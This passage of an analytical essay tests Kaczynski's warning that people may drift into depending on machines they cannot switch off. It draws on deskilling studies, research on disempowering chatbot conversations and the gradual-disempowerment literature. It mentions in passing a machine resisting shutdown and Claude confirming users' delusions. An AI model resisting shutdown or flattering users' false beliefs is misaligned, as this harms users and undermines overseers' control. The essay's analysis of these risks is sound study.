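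A sympathiser might answer that Moen has refuted Kaczynski's case for revolution but not his forecast. This is largely true, as Moen acknowledges. He grants that people face incentives to adopt technologies before anyone can regulate them, and notes that Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who favour human enhancement, have similar worries. They recommend research, stronger institutions and international cooperation. A reader who values medicine and long life can still dislike the prospect of machines being effectively in control, so the warning in paragraph 173 does not depend on Kaczynski's strange way of weighing technology's benefits and harms.

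Moen also objects to the forecast because Kaczynski later insisted that no society can predict its own behaviour over any considerable time, yet was sure that industrial society would end in extinction or in something like *Brave New World*. Moen slightly overstates that certainty, since Kaczynski had allowed for other outcomes in paragraph 177. The objection is also weaker against paragraph 173, where Kaczynski says only that people "might" drift.

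### Kaczynski's reply to Kurzweil and Kelly

In *The techies' wet-dreams* (2016), part of his book *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski, writing from prison, mocked Kurzweil, Kelly and others who expected technology to make them immortal. He argues that "self-propagating systems", such as governments and corporations, compete to survive and spread, and that natural selection favours those that do not give up an advantage to be kind. In his view, they look after the old and the disabled now because they need everybody else's goodwill. He argues that when machines can do all the useful work, these systems will have no reason to look after anyone, and those that get rid of people will outcompete the rest.

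Kaczynski's 2016 argument differs from the one he made in 1995. In paragraph 173 of the earlier text, people hand over decisions because they like the results, and in paragraph 174 a tiny elite might decide whether everyone else lives. In the 2016 version, competition drives the handover to machines, and the elite are as disposable as everyone else. These changes fill two of the gaps in the 1995 passage. The argument also no longer requires machines that do everything better than people. They could be hopeless at music, conversation and tact, provided they were better at the technical decisions that keep a system ahead of its rivals.

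He used the same reasoning against Kurzweil's hope that people would keep up by merging with machines. He argued that a hybrid would keep its human part only while that part was useful, and would lose compassion or the desire for freedom as soon as either became a disadvantage.

The argument's weak point is its comparison with natural selection. People can regulate corporations and vote governments out, whereas a species has no such control over its evolution, and people do not have to be economically useful to vote. Pensioners, for example, are a large group that employers no longer need, yet politicians court them. As evidence that the systems were already growing callous, Kaczynski collected press reports of cuts to pensions and benefits, but he said only that these "may well indicate" the trend. He would reply that countries that spend money on economically useless people will lose to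 those that do not. That may be true in a war for survival, but he does not show that every country is always in one.

Kaczynski ends by calling the techies' beliefs a religion, "Technianity", arising from anxiety about the future. Even if he was right about their motives, they could still be right about the machines. Similarly, his crimes do not settle whether he was right about people's dependence on machines.

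### Altered quotations

Joy had granted "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". When Feral House published Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* in 2010, it used Joy's sentence as an endorsement but replaced "this single passage" with "[Kaczynski's writing]". The change turned a concession about three paragraphs into praise for Kaczynski's writing as a whole.

The publisher made a worse change by cutting Joy's condemnation of Kaczynski from the endorsement without an ellipsis. In the essay, Joy calls Kaczynski's actions "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane" in the sentence just before he calls him a Luddite. Kaczynski complained in an author's note that he had no control over how the book was promoted, so the alteration was probably not his. But he did cite Joy in his foreword, along with the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner, to show that expecting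 disaster from technology was "not an eccentric opinion". None of the three shared his conclusion that civilisation must collapse.

Other changes look like carelessness. In July 2001, after Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* came out, the technology site Slashdot ran *A.I. and the Future*, which dropped the word "just" from Kaczynski's statement that people won't be able to "just turn the machines off". His wording leaves room for a slower or more careful way of doing it, which the misquotation rules out. The article's opening changes the meaning more, by having Kaczynski predict that humanity "will" drift into dependence, where he had written "might". The writer wished that the "demented creature" had not expressed himself through murder, "because he sure has a point".

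Some of Slashdot's readers disagreed. One pointed out that police officers direct cars when traffic lights fail, and that people cook on grills and live in tents after a hurricane. This reader argued that people would also adapt to losing their machines. Another thought that the takeover was already happening in air traffic control, without the computers intending it, and that the pilot would end up as an emergency backup who could do little in an emergency. People can cope with a great deal, as the hurricane example shows, but they usually do so with help from places where the machines still work.

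Kelly kept the word "just" but joined the passage to sentences from elsewhere in the manifesto. After "suicide", his quotation has two dots and then a prediction that technology will gain almost complete control over human behaviour. A reader could easily conclude that paragraph 173 is about manipulating people, when it is about relying on machines.

Slashdot and Kelly both have "more of their decisions", or a close misprint of it, and both omit the same "as", like the versions in Kurzweil's book and Joy's essay. They probably took the passage from one of those, or from a shared faulty source, rather than from the *Post*. Both still credit it to Kaczynski, although Kurzweil's layout made it easy to mistake Kurzweil for the author.

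In April 2023 the writer Jason Crawford published *Quote quiz*, in which he replaced "machines" in the passage with "AI", disclosed the change, and asked readers who had written it. One reader gave a 20 per cent chance to Marvin Minsky or another early AI researcher, 18 per cent to whoever had first raised the idea of superintelligence, and 15 per cent to Alan Turing. He gave a 39 per cent chance that all his guesses were wrong, which they were. His guesses are better evidence than Joy's anecdote that the passage can pass for the work of an AI expert, but he was only one reader, and the new wording made an AI expert seem more likely. The change also turned many machines into a single AI that somebody might switch off, which makes the problem look simpler than it is. Crawford said he was interested in how early someone had held the view, and did not want to discredit it or promote its source.

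### Kaczynski in the debate about AI

When Kaczynski died in June 2023, the newsletter Pessimists Archive summarised his scenarios fairly accurately, then used them to argue against people who wanted to restrict AI. It warned that "the very AI doomerism Kaczynski amplifies" could lead to over-regulation, which would leave powerful AI in the hands of the few, the outcome he feared. It also pointed out that more people had jobs than ever before, 28 years after he predicted a growing surplus of workers.

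The employment figures count against Kaczynski's forecast in paragraph 175, at least up to 2023. They have no bearing on paragraph 173, since people can all have jobs and still depend on machines to make decisions. A bad man's agreement with a view is also no evidence against it. One reader of the newsletter made a similar point, calling the "ravings of the deranged" negligible evidence either way, and added that people could pause one exceptionally dangerous technology without stopping all the others.

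Joy's essay has had a similar revival. Around spring 2024, Pethokoukis reported that social media users had rediscovered it, and cited a post by Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. He called the essay a favourite of conspiracy theorists, "right up there" with Kaczynski's manifesto. The comparison makes Joy look worse without answering his argument, and it obscures how little of the manifesto he defended.

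The political theorist Paul Sagar discussed Kaczynski's popularity in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, published in UnHerd on 26 November 2026. He notes that the manifesto still sells well and has thousands of favourable reviews online. That week, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of Kaczynski's letters had gone viral because he had predicted in it that AI would end human-centred mathematics. According to a caption with the essay, something has gone seriously wrong if a worldview is "only a few premises away" from the Unabomber's. But it matters which premises they are, because someone who shares Kaczynski's view of dependence and rejects his view that medicine is hardly a benefit, as Moen does, is far from wanting civilisation to collapse.

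Admiring Kaczynski is different from finding one of his arguments persuasive. The philosopher David Skrbina, who wrote the introduction to *Technological Slavery*, called him a revolutionary for our times, though Moen stresses that Skrbina does not endorse Kaczynski's calls for violence. Sagar's example is Luigi Mangione, who, Sagar writes, shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. Mangione had reviewed Kaczynski's ideas on Goodreads in January 2024, and in his journal he criticised Kaczynski for killing indiscriminately. Sagar doubts that anyone will ever know how far Kaczynski influenced Mangione. The target was the health insurance industry, not intelligent machines, and Sagar does not connect the killing with paragraph 173.

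Researchers on extremism treat Kaczynski as an important figure. Jordyn Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, calls him the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism. Abrams distinguishes people whose only aim is to destroy technology from anarchists, eco-fascists and others who add hostility to technology to an existing cause. She also cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association does not show that the fear causes the support, and far more people express support for violence in surveys than commit it. Abrams also says that legitimate grievances lie behind much of the hostility to AI.

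*'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports a concern that people promoting AI can create a sense of desperation by describing it as inevitable and disruptive. Brown and Duguid had worried in 2001 that Joy's gloom would disarm society in much the same way. Anyone who tells the public that AI is coming whatever people do shares Kaczynski's premise that nobody could steer technology, from which he concluded that his readers had to destroy it.

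## Whether people could switch off the AI they now depend on

In 1999 Kurzweil thought that people already depended on computers, but that the computers were not yet intelligent. AI systems now do much of the thinking he expected from later computers, so researchers can test parts of Kaczynski's argument if they first define what it means to be unable to turn a machine off.

### When an off switch is usable

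Switching a system off is a realistic option only while doing so would harm people less than leaving it on. How much switching it off would harm them depends on what they can still do without it.

In an invented example, an AI system runs a power grid and does as much harm as losing half the grid's output would. In year 1, the staff can supply 90 per cent of the power by hand. Switching the system off is worthwhile because it would lose only 10 per cent of the output. By year 10, the older staff have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and those who remain can supply only 20 per cent. Switching off would now lose 80 per cent, so people are better off putting up with the harm. The switch still works and the system is no more harmful than before, but people are less able to run the grid without it.

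If the staff can supply a fraction *f* of the output without the AI and the harm is worth a fraction *h*, switching off makes sense only while 1 − *f* is less than *h*. In the example, it stops making sense when the fallback drops below 50 per cent. If the fallback shrinks by the same amount each year, that happens shortly after year 6, and there may be no failure that day to alert anyone. Worse harm can change the answer again, and harm worth 90 per cent of the output would justify switching off even in year 10. Kaczynski's word "suicide" fits only if the fallback is close to nothing and people cannot live without the output.

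The example also assumes that the same people bear the harm and the loss. If the grid's owners profit from the system while their customers suffer, the owners may leave it on even in year 1.

A machine that resists being switched off is a separate problem, which could arise even where people would lose nothing by stopping it.

### What people hand over

More than 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT in 2025, according to a figure cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of dependence, since one person may ask ChatGPT for recipes and another may run a business with it. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They and their colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could distort people's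 beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Less serious cases were more common. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for this kind of harm. Some users asked Claude what to write to a partner, accepted its wording and came straight back for the next message. A few consulted it before almost everything they did, even to decide whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limits.

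Those few users seem unable to manage without the machine, but they depend on it to run their own lives. Kaczynski was writing about the decisions that keep a society running, and Sharma and colleagues were not trying to measure those. They filtered out purely technical conversations, and their scale for delegated decisions gives the lowest rating when Claude helps only with low-stakes or technical tasks. An engineer who let Claude write the control software for a power grid would probably get that rating. Software development made up about 40 per cent of use, so the study may have missed much of the delegation most relevant to paragraph 173.

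The findings are more useful for explaining why people delegate decisions. The only reason Kaczynski gave was that machines' decisions would bring better results than people's. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Some who sent messages that Claude had drafted regretted it immediately; one typical complaint was "it wasn't me". People may therefore hand over a decision because they like the answer, whether or not it is a good one. That would make the drift into dependence more likely than Kaczynski supposed, because machines would not have to make better decisions than people. It should also make the drift easier to reverse, since people who never needed the help can do without it.

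Among conversations that users had rated, the worrying kinds became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different kinds of users were leaving ratings.

### Whether people lose the skill

Paragraph 173 warns that decisions may become too complex for people to make, but people can also get worse at decisions they used to make well. The evidence for this in medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, which was about colonoscopy.

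Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the AI was on some days and off others, following a random schedule. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before it was introduced with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after. If the AI caused this drop, it made the doctors about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma without its help within months.

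AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier as a result and saw a somewhat different group of patients. The fall was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

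With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. That was higher than the 22.4 per cent they managed without it in the same months, but lower than the 28.4 per cent they had managed before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the benefits of AI in many randomised trials may come partly from doctors doing worse without it. If so, dependence can make a machine look better than it is. People would keep handing over decisions because the machine outperforms them, even though it does so partly because they are out of practice.

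A later trial in Norway was more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after they gave it up. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then to 36.3 per cent without it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. But some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a Japanese study, was also encouraging.

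Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, whose results may well be compatible. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and people can probably recover their concentration faster than they can relearn a skill. But all the Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so the trial cannot show what would happen to doctors who had learned with AI from the start.

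Losing a skill does not always matter. Sharma and colleagues, for example, do not count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. That seems right while GPS works, but someone deciding whether to switch it off would have to take the lost skill into account.

### What happened when people stopped using AI

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to its two top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at short notice. The US government had imposed export controls on the models, citing national security, and *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the company would disable them for everyone. About two and a half weeks later, the government agreed to lift the controls, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

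People survived the suspension, but they could still use other companies' models, so it is weak evidence of how much harm losing AI altogether would do. Even to measure the harm from losing these two models, someone would have to count the work that customers left undone or did worse.

The government was also trying to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. By early June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

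Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's AI. In *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) describe agencies clamouring for new AI tools after the White House tried and failed to ban the company's products. Later in June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. At the time, the United States and its closest intelligence allies were warning that advanced AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and the defence against them.

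In August a federal judge called the government's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). But the Pentagon continued to label the company a supply-chain risk, and in late September Anthropic lost a legal fight to remove the label, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

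The officials disagreed about whether to stop using a product that many of them wanted. Such disagreement can make AI hard to switch off, since no single person controls the decision, but this is far from the warning's claim that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. The Pentagon was also looking for other AI, not preparing to work without it, and its complaint was that Claude had too many limits. The episode is good evidence that a large organisation can start changing its AI supplier, but almost no evidence about whether it could do without AI.

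### "Gradual Disempowerment" and "AI as Normal Technology"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest modern case for a danger like the one in paragraph 173. It argues that people could lose their influence over society through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without any takeover. The paper does not cite Kaczynski, Kurzweil or Joy, but its argument closely resembles the one in paragraph 173, since in both the machines need not be hostile and people only do what seems sensible at each step.

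The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike, and partly because institutions cannot run without them. Companies need workers, whose wages make them customers. States need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. If AI did all this work, companies and states could prosper while neglecting people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The comparison gives the argument some support, but Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, so strong institutions may be able to resist the pressure.

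Like Kaczynski in his 2016 book, they expect competition to drive the change. They add that companies growing rich from AI can spend money on politics and the media to weaken any limits on it.

They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so a fallback can shrink before the machine is ready. In the grid example, young engineers might choose not to learn manual control in year 2 because they expect the job to be gone by year 10, and so help to make the system indispensable.

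Kaczynski feared that people would depend on the machines too much to turn them off. Kulveit and colleagues fear instead that institutions will stop needing people. People might then lack the power to make a company or government stop running a system, even if they could live without it.

Unlike Kaczynski, they suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenues and strengthening democracy. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They describe how it could happen but have not measured whether it is happening. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies and states still needed people for important work, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

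The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They allow that AI could transform society, since they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. But they expect its effects to arrive gradually, as those of earlier technologies did, and argue that people can stay in control of it. If so, institutions would have time to notice that people were losing the ability to manage without AI, and to respond.

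*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is a fair point, and it matters here because the drift described in paragraph 173 is also gradual. A slow change gives a hospital or a power company time to protect its staff's skills, but those skills can still disappear if nobody uses that time.

### From dependence to control

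People depend heavily on electricity without being controlled by it. Unlike electricity, AI may make decisions. But patients also depend on their doctors' decisions, and they keep some control because they can judge the results and change doctors.

In colonoscopy, people can still check some of the AI's work. A pathologist can examine a growth the AI has marked and say whether it is an adenoma, but if the AI misses one, it may be years before anyone finds out. Kaczynski's conclusion becomes more plausible as more decisions involve errors that can go unnoticed for that long.

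Replacing one system with another is also a safeguard. If a rival AI could run 95 per cent of the invented grid in year 10, switching off the harmful system would mean losing 5 per cent of it instead of 80, and the threat of being replaced would give the system's maker a reason to fix it. The Pentagon's search for alternatives to Claude suggests that such a choice existed in 2026. Replacement would not help if the rivals had the same fault, or if the harm came from relying on AI at all. People's own skills may also keep declining as they move from one system to the next, leaving them able to give up any particular system but not AI altogether.

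Withdrawal can also be gradual, which is probably the best answer to the word "suicide". The grid's staff in year 10 can leave the system on while they retrain, rather than lose 80 per cent of the power at once or suffer the harm for ever. If after three years they can supply 90 per cent of the power without it, they can switch it off and lose only 10 per cent. They will have suffered no more harm in those three years than if they had done nothing, though they will have had to retrain. The Norwegian trial lends this some support, since the doctors who gave up AI did about as well as they had before they used it.

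Retraining people works only if stopping the harm can wait and somebody still knows how to teach the work. Somebody also has to pay for it, and a company that keeps spare staff trained has higher costs than a competitor that does not. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI will be much less effective unless most countries adopt them, because countries that limit AI may fall behind. A regulator could remove the disadvantage within one country by requiring every company to keep a fallback, but it could not remove the disadvantage against companies in other countries.

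Professions could set such requirements too. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers how doctors should acquire and maintain the competence to benefit from AI tools. Using AI well is a different skill from working without it, and some practice without AI may not be enough to preserve the latter. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations without it, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. If AI caused the decline, a hospital that wanted to be able to switch it off would have to keep checking how well its doctors did without it.
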